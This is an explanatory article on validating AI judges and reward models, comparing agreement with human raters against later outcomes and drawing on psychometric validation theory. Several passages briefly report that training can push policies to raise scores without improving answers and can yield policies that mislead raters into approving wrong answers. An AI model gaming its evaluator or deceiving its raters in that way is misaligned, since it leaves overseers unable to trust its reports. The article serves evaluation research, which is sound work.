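# Validating AI evaluators against downstream outcomes

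## AI evaluators and two ways of checking them

An AI evaluator is a program that scores the output of another AI system. Evaluators grade chatbot answers, summaries, computer code and whole conversations, in quantities too large for human staff to read. The people who build evaluators mostly check them by comparing their scores with those of human raters. Another method compares the scores with what happened afterwards, such as whether the answer proved right, the customer's problem was solved or anyone was harmed. Psychologists have faced the same choice for about a century when checking whether tests for job applicants predict job performance, and much of the vocabulary for these checks comes from them.

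Evaluators come in two main forms. One is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) that receives another model's output together with written criteria and returns a verdict. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that an LLM judge can score a single answer, choose between two or rank a list, with or without a reference answer to compare against. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), which examines judges for an AI dental-hygiene coach, describes them as cheaper and faster than human grading.

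A reward model is a model that developers train to return a number for any answer, usually so that they can then train another model to raise that number. The training data, as *Beyond Correctness* (2025) describes, are typically pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the difference between two scores, r(A) and r(B), into a probability:

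P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73 percent of the time, and if A scores two points more, about 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The score therefore predicts what raters would choose, and training uses no data on what happened to people who used the answers.

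### What the scores are for

The simplest use of the scores is to report quality. For example, a company can use a judge to measure what share of support requests its agent resolves. The result can also affect what customers are charged. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, charges for its AI agents by the "automated resolution". In chat, it generally counts one after 72 hours without activity, provided that an AI evaluation has approved the bot's response. In its marketing, Zendesk describes this evaluation as a review of the entire conversation, on top of rule-based checks, to confirm that the customer's problem was solved.

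Developers also use scores to choose among outputs. *RewardBench 2* (2025) describes best-of-n selection, in which a system samples n answers to one prompt, scores each and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model that wrote them. Developers use the same procedure to build training data, keeping only the answers that score well. Sometimes they also choose among answers to different prompts. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding ten points to every answer to one prompt would leave the fit unchanged. A reward model can therefore rank the answers to each prompt well and still be unreliable for comparing answers to different prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) point out in *Poolwise* that common benchmarks for reward models compare only answers to the same prompt.

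Training is the most demanding use of an AI evaluator. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers, and the evaluator scores them. An algorithm then shifts the policy towards the kind of answer that scored high, and the cycle repeats. *Rufus-Air* (2026) documents a recipe in which a reward model generates all the rewards at this stage. The prompts come from a dataset that includes human preference labels, but the training does not use those labels. LLM judges can also supply rewards. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-support agent at the company T-Tech for which judges supplied part of the training reward and also measured the result, by flagging unsupported statements in the agent's answers.

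An evaluator's mistakes matter more in some of these uses than in others. When a report averages scores, errors on single answers may cancel out. Best-of-n selection keeps the highest-scoring answer, and answers that the evaluator overrates are more likely than others to score highest. Training changes the policy to raise the score, whether or not the answers improve.

### One support conversation, checked twice

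For example, a customer tells an online shop's AI support agent that a refund has not arrived. The agent replies that it will come within three days, and the customer thanks the agent and leaves. An LLM judge reads the conversation and marks it as resolved. The shop can check this verdict by asking experienced support staff the same question about the same conversation and comparing their answers with the judge's. Or it can wait a week and see whether the customer comes back about the refund.

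The two checks can give different results even when the staff are careful. Suppose the payment system has dropped the refund. The reply was polite and correct about the shop's policy, and nothing in the text shows that the money will never arrive. The judge and the staff therefore both mark the conversation as resolved, but the customer writes again on the fifth day.

Some invented figures for 1,000 such conversations show how far apart the two results can lie.

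| | Staff: resolved | Staff: not resolved | Customer stayed away for seven days | Customer came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: resolved (800) | 760 | 40 | 600 | 200 |
| Judge: not resolved (200) | 40 | 160 | 120 | 80 |

The judge and the staff give the same verdict in 920 of 1,000 conversations. The correlation between their verdicts is .75, as is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. The judge's verdicts match the customers' behaviour much less closely, with a correlation of .13. A quarter of the customers whose conversations it passed came back, compared with 40 percent of those whose conversations it failed.

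Most published checks are the kind shown in the left half of the table. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) lists the forms they take: correlations with human quality ratings, correlations between the rankings of whole systems, agreement with people's choices between two answers, and agreement with the pooled labels of several people. According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), teams commonly treat the judge as a valid replacement for the experts if agreement passes a chosen threshold, and rely on its ratings alone from then on.

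The bank Nubank uses both checks on the AI judges for its customer support agent (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026, *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*). It requires a minimum level of agreement among human raters before it trusts automated verdicts. It then runs A/B tests on versions of the agent that pass the judges, assigning users at random to one of two versions. In these tests it tracks a customer survey and the share of requests that the agent settles without a human.

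### The vocabulary of test validation

A criterion is a recorded measure of an outcome that an investigator uses to check a test. *Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), lists absenteeism, turnover and job performance among the most common criteria in its field. In the shop, the outcome is that the refund problem has been resolved, and the criterion is that the customer sends no new message about it within seven days. The two differ because a customer who gives up also sends no message. Psychologists call it deficiency when a criterion records too little and contamination when it records too much.

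The length of the wait is also a choice. Kustomer's *Repeat Contact Rate*, a glossary entry from another software vendor, gives 7 to 30 days as the typical window, while the T-Tech team used 48 hours. The customer who returned on the fifth day would count as a failure in the shop's records but a success under a 48-hour rule.

The validity coefficient is the correlation between a test's scores and the criterion. It ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation, and is .13 in the invented table. In *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991), the National Research Council gives a hypothetical example of 400 workers with a coefficient of .40, which it calls not unusual in practice. Of the 100 workers with low test scores, 47 do unacceptable work, compared with 2 of the 100 with high scores. The test is clearly useful to an employer, even though 2 of the low scorers do superior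 work.

Reliability is the consistency of a measure, so a judge is reliable if it returns the same verdict when it reads the same conversation twice. Some reliability is necessary because scores that vary at random cannot predict anything well. But *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) observes that an instrument can be reliable without being valid. For example, a judge that passed every conversation ending in "thank you" would be perfectly consistent, but it would have wrongly passed the lost-refund conversation.

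Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a judge's scores in a particular way for a particular use. The same judge may be valid for finding rude replies but invalid for counting solved problems, so calling it "validated" is incomplete without stating the use.

### Criterion-oriented validation

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, call a study "criterion-oriented" when the investigator cares about some criterion, gives people a test, obtains an independent measure of the criterion for the same people and computes the correlation. The study is predictive if the criterion is measured some time after the test, and concurrent if both are measured at essentially the same time. In either case, the investigator need not care about the behaviour in the test itself. They note that an employer has no interest in whether a worker can manipulate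 blocks, but that the score on a block test may predict something the employer does care about.

Scoring a conversation today and counting returns over the next seven days is a predictive study. Comparing the judge with support staff who read the same transcript is a concurrent study, with the staff's opinion as the criterion. Cronbach and Meehl say that concurrent studies suit cases where one test is meant to replace another, such as a multiple-choice spelling test replacing dictation. Most developers think of an LLM judge this way, as a substitute for a human grader. Unlike a job applicant, a transcript does not change over time, so a team can run a new judge on last year's conversations, whose outcomes it already has. The result can stand in for a predictive study only if the judge's input contains no trace of the outcome, such as a later message left in the file.

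Using an agreement threshold to validate an AI judge relies on an inference that the psychologists Spiker and McCandless proposed for tests. If a new test predicts scores on an older, well-established one, they reasoned, it can be assumed to predict whatever the older test has been shown to predict. Here the judge is the new test and the human raters are the older one. Cronbach and Meehl accepted the inference only when the two tests correlate so highly that almost nothing reliable in either is independent of the other.

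Arithmetic shows why they were so strict. Let a be the correlation between judge and raters, and b the correlation between raters and outcome. The correlation between judge and outcome must then lie between

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) and ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

Suppose the raters' verdicts correlate .30 with the outcome. If a is .75, the judge's validity coefficient could be anywhere from −.41 to .86. The range is still −.01 to .58 when a is .95, and it narrows to .16 to .43 when a is .99. Real data will seldom reach the ends of these ranges, and yes-or-no verdicts narrow them somewhat. But the judge and the raters may agree because of something unrelated to the outcome, such as a shared liking for courteous replies, and differ in the part of their verdicts that is related to it. The same formula also allows a judge to predict the outcome better than the raters do, and a strict agreement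 threshold could reject such a judge.

Agreement with fallible raters can still be a sensible way to begin validating a measure. Cronbach and Meehl recall that Binet's intelligence scale was first accepted because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions, and that without this match it would have been discarded, as other measures were. Later evidence supported the scale independently of teachers' opinions, and psychologists came to trust a high score over three complaining teachers.

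### Nearer and further outcomes

Studies differ widely in what they count as an outcome. The outcome closest to the evaluator is a checkable answer, such as whether a sum is right, a program passes its tests, or a refund has reached the account. These checks cost little and can be made within minutes or days, but much of what people ask of language models has no checkable answer.

A more distant outcome is the performance of a policy trained with the evaluator, which tests how well the evaluator works as a training signal. For example, a team trains one support agent with judge A and another with judge B, then compares the agents on tasks that neither judge scores. Each training run yields a single data point, so these studies compare few evaluators or use small models.

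User behaviour is a more distant outcome, such as whether customers return, ask for a human, or cancel. These records reflect many things besides the quality of a reply, and improving one measure can worsen another. Gupta and colleagues note that a company can usually raise satisfaction by handing frustrated customers to human staff, but this lowers its self-service rate. Long-run welfare is the most distant outcome, such as whether a patient who took a chatbot's advice stayed well, or whether a borrower got out of debt. People often care about this most, but it may take years to show and has many causes, and hardly anyone records it in a form that can be traced to a particular answer. Thorndike, writing in 1949 about personnel selection, called the complete final goal of a selection programme the "ultimate criterion", and the National Research Council describes it as an abstraction far removed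 from anything that investigators measure in practice. Investigators therefore measure a nearer outcome, called a surrogate, and have to show that it changes with the outcome they care about.

Besides an outcome measure's distance from the evaluation, it matters whether the measure is itself a rating. When a team trains a policy with a reward model and then asks people to vote on the policy's answers, the votes test a prediction in that they come after the training, but they are more opinion of the kind the reward model learned from. Military psychologists had the same problem in the Second World War. They had checked their tests for aircrew against the completion of training, and a US Navy group under John Jenkins wanted a criterion closer to combat. According to the National Research Council, they asked experienced pilots to name two men they would be glad to fly with and two they would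 not. Combat was further from the test than training was, but the group measured it by colleagues' opinions. A customer survey is somewhere in between, because it records the opinion of the person who had to deal with the answer's consequences.

Cronbach and Meehl warned that in some situations "the criterion is no more valid than the test". Their example is a psychiatrist's rating of a patient as rigid, based partly on the patient having straightened a desk blotter. They argued that if a test score correlates with such a rating, we should conclude that the test and the psychiatrist respond to some common factor, and that calling one of them the criterion adds nothing. The same warning applies to support staff who have only the transcript to judge from.

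In *LLJ Cards*, a set of guidelines for using judges, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) write that the usual workflow ends with a correlation between the judge and a reference metric, and they object that this covers only one aspect of validity. For some purposes that aspect may be all that matters. If a shop wants to know which replies break its house style, the editors who own the style guide decide, so a judge only has to agree with them. But neither the staff nor the judge can tell by reading the replies whether a refund problem has gone away. Most uses of evaluators lie somewhere between these two, and it is an open question whether agreement with raters is enough for reporting quality, choosing among answers, or training a policy that will then talk to millions of people.

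## Studies of agreement with human raters

The practice of accepting an LLM judge because it agrees with people dates largely from 2023. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended questions, which had no reference answers and were slow and costly for people to rate. They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and collected answers from six models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and cast about 3,000 votes. OpenAI's GPT-4 judged the same pairs and agreed with a human rater 85 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent between two human raters.

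These figures leave out ties, which include any pair on which GPT-4's verdict changed when the order of the answers was swapped. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66 percent of the time, and people agreed with each other 63 percent of the time. Agreement also depended on the chatbots being compared, from about 70 percent for pairs with similar win rates to nearly 100 percent for those furthest apart. A developer comparing two versions of the same support agent will usually see agreement near the lower end.

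The study by Zheng and colleagues supports its main conclusion, that a strong judge can approximate human preferences. But they also called these preferences "a direct measure of a chatbot's utility", which they did not test. There is some reason for doubt, because in a small test on ten maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. The failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 solved each problem first and was shown its solution while judging.

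Researchers still usually validate AI evaluators against human votes. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call correlation with human judgment the field's default validity test.

### Correcting for chance

Percent agreement is easy to misread when one verdict is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

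κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share we would expect if each rater gave verdicts at random, but at that rater's usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose support staff and a judge both check the same 1,000 replies for offensive language. Each marks 60 as offensive, but only ten were marked by both.

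| | Staff: offensive | Staff: not offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: offensive | 10 | 50 |
| Judge: not offensive | 50 | 890 |

The judge and the staff agree on 900 replies, or 90 percent. Chance alone would produce agreement of .94 × .94 + .06 × .06 = .8872, so kappa is (.9000 − .8872) / (1 − .8872) = .11. A judge that never marked anything would agree with the staff more often, on 940 replies, but its kappa would be 0. In the refund example, where both verdicts were fairly common, 92 percent agreement gave a kappa of .75.

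Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, calculated raw agreement and kappa for 21 judges from nine providers, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, raw agreement was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points above kappa for every judge. They conclude that a judge with 85 percent agreement has a kappa of only about .48.

Chance probably explains only part of the gap between the raw agreement of 85 percent and the kappa of .48. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, but their kappa seems to include them. If chance agreement is about one third, as they assume, raw agreement of 85 percent would give a kappa of .78. A kappa of .48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65 percent, close to GPT-4's 2023 result with ties included. By this calculation, ties account for about 20 points of the gap and chance for 17. On RewardBench, a benchmark in which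 every pair has a designated better answer, the average gap was only about 10 points. The warning about the 85 percent figure still holds, because that figure covers only comparisons in which people had a clear preference.

Norman and colleagues also tested the same judges on JudgeBench, 350 items labelled for objective correctness instead of preference, and the ranking changed. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. The rank correlation between the two orderings, calculated from the published ranks, is about .50. Kappa ranged from .38 to .51 on MT-Bench but from .27 to .88 on JudgeBench, so judges that seem to predict preference almost equally well can differ greatly in how well they recognise correct answers.

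Repeatability was a poor guide to a judge's quality. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest test-retest reliability on MT-Bench (.992, where 1 is perfect) but also the strongest position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Swapping the two answers changed its verdict on 19 percent of MT-Bench pairs and 37 percent of JudgeBench pairs.

Norman and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, reporting kappa, swapping the order of answers, repeating each judgment at least three times, and using both a preference benchmark and a correctness benchmark. Of these checks, only the correctness benchmark compares the judge's verdicts with something other than raters' preferences or the judge's other verdicts.

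### Items with several defensible ratings

Kappa assumes that each item has one label to agree on. Usually, several people each choose one option for an item, and the investigator combines their choices into a "gold label". But some replies are offensive on one reasonable reading and harmless on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this "rating indeterminacy" and proposes letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable.

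When raters must choose one label for ambiguous replies, agreement with them can favor the judge that is worse for the intended use. Suppose a shop has 100 replies to check, of which 60 are clearly harmless, 20 are clearly offensive and 20 could be read either way. Staff who must choose one label call the 20 ambiguous replies harmless. Judge A flags only 15 of the clearly offensive replies, so it agrees with the staff on 95 replies. Judge B flags all 20 clearly offensive replies and all 20 ambiguous ones, so it agrees on only 80 and looks worse. But if the shop wants to hold back any reply that a sensible customer could find offensive, judge B makes the right decision every time, while judge A lets 25 such replies through.

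The result depends on how people and models choose between two answers that both seem reasonable. An earlier version of the study, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates this effect from genuine differences in interpretation and from lapses of attention. All three can produce the same pattern of votes, so a gold label doesn't show which one caused a disagreement.

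Guerdan and colleagues compared two ways of recording human opinion, forced choices and fuller ratings, on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. Judges selected with forced choices performed up to 31 percent worse than those selected with fuller ratings. The recording method can therefore change which judge is selected, even before anyone looks at outcomes. Both performance figures still depend on what raters consider reasonable.

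### Correct order, wrong level

Raters can agree on which answers are better but disagree on how good they are. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, give the example of a worker with paralegal experience who rates five AI-written case summaries 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, where 7 or more means usable without edits. An AI judge rates them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The order is the same, but the worker rates three summaries as usable and the judge rates none as usable.

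Researchers tested 33 judge configurations, built from several models and prompting methods, on 4,501 responses to workplace tasks. Workers with experience in the relevant occupation had rated the responses. Every configuration ordered pairs of responses better than chance, and the median one matched the workers on 63 percent of pairs, with a tie from the judge counting as half. The workers accepted 61.1 percent of the responses, while the judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9 percent for Llama 3.3 70B.

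An evaluator whose average score is close to that of human raters can still misestimate the acceptance rate. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored responses only 0.12 points higher than the workers did on average, on a nine-point scale, but it accepted 78.4 percent of them because many of its scores fell just above the cut-off. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose the configuration that ordered responses best on half of the tasks, then tested it on the other half. The chosen configurations misestimated the acceptance rate by an average of 10.5 percentage points, compared with 5.8 points when configurations were chosen for their accuracy on the acceptance rate itself.

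Best-of-n selection uses only the order of answers to one prompt, so a judge that is uniformly too strict does no harm there. But a company that reports a resolution rate, or charges for each conversation that a judge approves, needs the scores to be at the right level. The developer can correct the average by adjusting scores to match a sample of human ratings. Lyu and Thompson removed nearly all of the average error this way, but the adjusted scores still explained at most 8.5 percent of the variation in individual workers' ratings. Some of the unexplained variation must be noise in the ratings, since only one worker rated each response.

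### Stable verdicts and missed changes

Another common check is to make changes that should not matter, such as reordering or reformatting an answer, and see whether the verdict stays the same. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* distinguishes stability, the share of harmless edits that leave a judge's verdict unchanged, from sensitivity, the share of meaningful edits that change it. The paper proves that a judge can have any combination of the two rates, because they come from separate sets of edits. For example, a judge that gives every answer the same verdict has a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

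The researchers then measured the stability and sensitivity of seven judges deciding whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence. A harmless edit might change word order, while a meaningful one might change "in this basin" to "in all basins" or delete "may". Three people independently decided whether each edit made the claim stronger, so no language model set the correct answer. With each judge's cut-off set to keep stability at .90 or higher, average stability was .945 and average sensitivity was .319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the meaningful edits. Removing a hedge such as "may" changed the verdict only 21 percent of the time.

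The best of the seven, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a sensitivity of .56. Most of the others were also smaller, cheaper models, so stronger ones may detect more of the edits. The edits were deliberately small, whereas two answers from different chatbots usually differ in many ways at once. A judge can agree with people on most such pairs even if it cannot detect when one word is unsupported, which may be the error that matters to someone relying on the answer.

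### Why high agreement is not enough

Correcting for chance does not remove agreement that comes from a shared preference for irrelevant features, such as courtesy or length, because that preference is systematic. Some evidence suggests that surface features can account for much of the agreement in current studies. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* reports that a simple predictor using only features such as length, punctuation and formatting reproduced 67.4 percent of MT-Bench's human votes, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers could not tell whether people were voting for these features or for real quality that correlated with them. Lyu and Thompson trained a simple statistical model on word frequencies in responses, without telling it the worker's occupation. It matched the workers' order on 64.3 percent of pairs, compared with 65.8 percent for the best LLM judge. Agreement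 at these levels is therefore weak evidence that a judge assessed whether the work was sound.

A judge's agreement score also falls when the judge is right and the raters are wrong. Suppose that raters correctly classify 80 percent of answers as right or wrong. A judge that makes no mistakes agrees with them on 80 percent of answers. If a judge is correct on 90 percent and its errors are independent of the raters', it agrees with them on .9 × .8 + .1 × .2 = 74 percent. A judge that gives the same labels as the raters, including their mistakes, is correct on only 80 percent of answers but has 100 percent agreement. It would therefore pass an agreement threshold of 85 percent, which the perfect judge would fail.

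Human raters can be wrong, and training can produce policies that mislead them into approving wrong answers. In the MT-Bench study, researchers showed raters GPT-4's verdict when it differed from theirs. The raters found it reasonable in 75 percent of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34 percent. The raters may have recognized something they had missed, or GPT-4's explanation may have persuaded them of something false. Neither agreement figures nor the raters' willingness to change their votes can distinguish these cases.

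Overall agreement can also hide differences in where errors occur. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* compared 17 judges with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries. The researchers estimated each summary's quality and each rater's strictness, then measured how far individual ratings departed from what these estimates predicted, treating large departures as a sign that a case was hard to judge. People and models agreed moderately on quality, with a correlation of .37, but only weakly on which cases were hard, with a correlation of .145. When judging whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, 75 percent of ratings counted as hard for the models, compared with 51 percent for people. A team that sends staff only the cases that people find difficult would therefore miss many that are difficult for its judge.

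### When agreement is the right check

Sometimes human judgment is the thing to be measured. Whether a remark is offensive or a poem is enjoyable depends on how people react to it, so no later event could show that all of them were mistaken. Comparing an AI judge with human raters, as Zheng and colleagues did for preferences between chatbots, is therefore the right way to test whether it predicts such reactions.

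If human ratings are the target of measurement, the raters have to be the people whose reactions matter. Lyu and Thompson treat ratings this way, without assuming that they are objectively true, and so used workers with experience of the occupation. One or two raters may be too few. Huang and colleagues put the correlation between human raters at only about .45 for emotional-support conversations. They note that agreement on conversational quality remains low even with 100 ratings per item and varies with raters' identity and culture. An average rating may therefore hide two groups who want different things.

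Huang and colleagues respond by relying on checks that need no human ratings, including a test of whether judges from different model families agree. But several models can share a mistake, just as a model and a human rater can. Huang and colleagues say that their checks do not replace a trial with human raters using the same criteria.

Agreement with human raters can be the best evidence available when outcomes are slow or impossible to observe. A clinic choosing an AI judge to score advice on long-term illness cannot wait ten years to see how patients fare. Experienced clinicians have seen what happened to earlier patients, so their ratings carry some information about outcomes that ratings from people without that experience would lack. This is a reason to use expert raters for now and to check the judge's scores against outcomes if they become available, since an AI judge's scores can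 turn out to be unrelated to later events such as court rulings.

Finally, agreement is quick to measure and catches gross errors. Comparing a judge's labels with those staff have already given to fifty conversations can reveal within an afternoon that the judge has its labels reversed or passes everything. In the workplace study, Llama 3.3 70B gave nearly every response the same score and ranked one response above the other in only 5 percent of the pairs that workers distinguished. That is enough to reject it for ranking without outcome data.

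How strongly disagreement with human raters counts against a judge depends on how well their ratings predict the outcome. If the ratings correlate .90 with the outcome and the judge correlates only .20 with the ratings, the formula for three correlations limits the judge's validity coefficient to .61. If the ratings correlate only .30 with the outcome, the judge's coefficient could be anywhere from −.87 to .99, so the judge could be almost useless or far better than the raters.

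## When the outcome measure is itself flawed

Comparing an AI judge with outcomes is informative only if the outcomes are measured well. Psychologists have found it harder to measure job performance well than to make good tests for job applicants, and they call this difficulty the "criterion problem". According to the National Research Council, they mostly validated the tests against whatever measure was convenient, such as training grades or supervisors' ratings. In 1965 Rains Wallace criticised his fellow psychologists for concentrating "on criteria that are predictable rather than appropriate".

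American aircrew tests in the Second World War predicted success in training much better than performance in combat. The Army Air Force sent 1,311 applicants into pilot training regardless of their test scores. Everyone in the lowest of nine score bands dropped out or failed, compared with 23.9 percent of those in the highest. John Jenkins's Navy group had 2,872 combat pilots nominate good and bad flying partners. None of the tests designed to predict success in training predicted these nominations "to any marked degree", and the Army Air Force found the same with its own measures of combat performance.

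A low validity coefficient does not show whether the test or the criterion is flawed. The tests may have been irrelevant to combat, or the nominations may have been a poor measure of combat skill. Pilots could also name only men who had got through training, which removes most low scorers and weakens any correlation.

### Contamination and deficiency

Brogden and Taylor (1950), in *The Theory and Classification of Criterion Bias*, classified the ways a criterion can go wrong. SIOP's summary of their scheme lists deficiency (omitting pertinent elements), contamination (including extraneous ones), unequal steps on the measuring scale, and "distortion" (combining the elements with the wrong weights). The shop's seven-day count of returning customers is deficient because it misses customers who gave up. It is also contaminated if it depends on something unrelated to the refund, such as whether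 the shop's contact form was working that week.

Psychologists also use "contamination" more narrowly, for cases where the person who records the outcome already knows the test score. SIOP's example is a supervisor who learns that an employee did very well on a reasoning test and then rates that employee's decisions more favourably. The same could happen in the shop if the employee who decides whether each new message concerns an old refund can see the judge's verdict on the screen. If the verdict is "resolved", the employee may file doubtful messages as new problems. The judge's validity coefficient would then rise even though the judge had not improved.

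Random error in a criterion is less misleading than contamination or deficiency, which can change how judges rank. Random error lowers every judge's validity coefficient in the same proportion, so with enough data the better judge still has the higher coefficient. The National Research Council considers contamination most serious when the extraneous factor also affects the test scores, and deficiency most serious when the missing part is related to what the test measures.

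### The military's hands-on job tests

Outside the military, the most common criterion was supervisors' ratings, which had well-documented faults. Supervisors tend to give an employee similar marks on supposedly separate qualities, to mark too generously and to favour people they like. Researchers spent decades redesigning the rating forms, for instance by describing the behaviour each mark stood for, but accuracy did not consistently improve.

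In the 1980s the US armed services tried a more expensive criterion for validating their written entrance test, the ASVAB. They had been using grades in military training, which also came largely from written tests. In the Job Performance Measurement Project, examiners instead scored service members as they carried out tasks from their own jobs. The test for Marine riflemen included land navigation, first aid, communications and live firing. The services then compared these hands-on scores with cheaper measures of performance.

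| Cheaper measure | Correlation with hands-on score |
|---|---|
| Written job-knowledge tests (Army, Marine Corps, Navy) | .35 to .61 |
| Interviews about how to do the task (Air Force) | .54 to .81 |
| Performance ratings (Army) | .18 to .28 |
| Performance ratings (Navy, Air Force) | .09 to .45 |

Ratings were a poor substitute for watching someone do the job, but the low correlations do not mean the ratings were all error. Army research suggested that the ratings reflected effort, leadership and personal discipline. The hands-on tests were deficient too, because they did not measure these qualities. A soldier may perform a task well for an examiner but seldom do it properly on an ordinary day.

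Written job-knowledge tests looked like the more promising substitute, but they shared a format with the entrance test. In all 13 jobs for which the National Research Council could make the comparison, the entrance test predicted scores on the written job test better than it predicted scores on the hands-on test. The Council had expected this, because skill at taking written tests raises both written scores. Written tests may also be more reliable, but that probably explains little of the difference. For one Navy job, the Council used reliabilities of .85 for the written test and .72 for the hands-on test, a gap that would raise the correlation with the entrance test by only about 9 percent.

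The choice of outcome measure also affected which abilities seemed to matter. Among Marine riflemen, the verbal, quantitative and technical parts of the entrance test predicted the written job test about equally well, but the technical part best predicted the hands-on score. Within the hands-on test, land navigation correlated .51 with a general aptitude score from the entrance test and live firing only .13, so giving navigation more weight would have made the entrance test look more valid. Investigators who see the results before setting the weights could therefore choose, even unintentionally, weights that produce the coefficient they want.

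### How a shared taste produces a correlation

Simple arithmetic shows how large the effect of a shared factor can be. Suppose that a judge's score is A + B and the criterion is O + B. O is the real outcome, B is a taste for long answers, and A is everything else that affects the judge's score. All three are independent and have the same variance, v. Only B appears in both sums, so the covariance of score and criterion is v. Each sum has a variance of 2v, which gives

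correlation = v / √(2v × 2v) = 0.5.

The judge's score contains no information about the outcome, yet its validity coefficient is higher than the .40 that the National Research Council calls not unusual for a useful employment test. A weaker shared taste also produces a correlation. If B accounts for a share s of the variance in the judge's scores and a share t of the variance in the criterion, the correlation is √(s × t). With a fifth of the variance in each, it is .20, higher than the judge's .13 in the refund example.

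Suppose we add a second judge whose score doesn't depend on length. Its score is O plus random error with three times the variance of O, so it correlates .50 with the real outcome but only .35 with the contaminated criterion. A team that chose between the two judges by their validity coefficients against that criterion would pick the first, whose score is unrelated to the real outcome.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four AI judges and found a bias related to response length in all but one, Skywork. If customers gave higher survey marks to longer replies, judges that also favoured longer replies would score better when validated against the survey.

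The team can compare only answers of similar length, which in the example removes the false correlation entirely. But longer replies sometimes solve more problems, and then this correction also removes some of the judge's real validity. The correction also works only for features that someone has thought to measure. A criterion that nobody's taste can influence, such as whether the refund reached the account, avoids both difficulties.

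### Labels recorded after seeing the model's answer

Many teams save time by asking people to review a model's labels rather than to write their own. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers that tested how this affects the labels.

The crowdworkers labelled 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination, choosing from 20 themes such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some worked without help, while others saw GPT-4's suggested labels.

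Without suggestions, the majority chose only 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 had given. With suggestions, they chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the labels appeared on the screen. The overlap stayed in this range even when a note said the suggestions came from AI. Schroeder and colleagues used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong and missing labels, was .47 against the unaided labels and .79 against the assisted ones, although GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from .44 to .79 when people had seen its suggestions.

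Some of the increase could be real, because a suggestion may remind people of a theme they overlooked. The task has no independent answer key to settle this. But the suggestions also changed the findings an analyst would draw from the data. The number of excerpts labelled "basing decisions on data", for example, rose from 4 to 19. Crowdworkers on an ambiguous task may be unusually easy to influence, and Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether specialists would resist more.

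The remedy is to record the human label before showing the model's. In this experiment, that would have taken no extra time, since people who saw the model's suggestions were no faster. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that followed this order. An automated filter flagged 286 possibly broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark for coding agents, and five engineers reviewed each one. They formed a judgment from the task, its tests and the reference solution before reading the automated analysis. The engineers identified 249 broken tasks and the automated pipeline 200, so they were not just copying it. But they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged, so their review cannot show how many broken tasks the filter missed.

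Blind recording matters for AI judges too. In one test in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five models compared pairs of summaries that a single language model had written. When labels falsely attributed one summary to an older kind of system, the models moved 29 to 51 percent of the probability to the verdict the labels favoured.

### Judges related to the training data

Hiding names and scores does not help if a judge's preferences have already shaped the answers. This can happen when a model judges a policy trained on data that it or a related model wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged these student models against each other.

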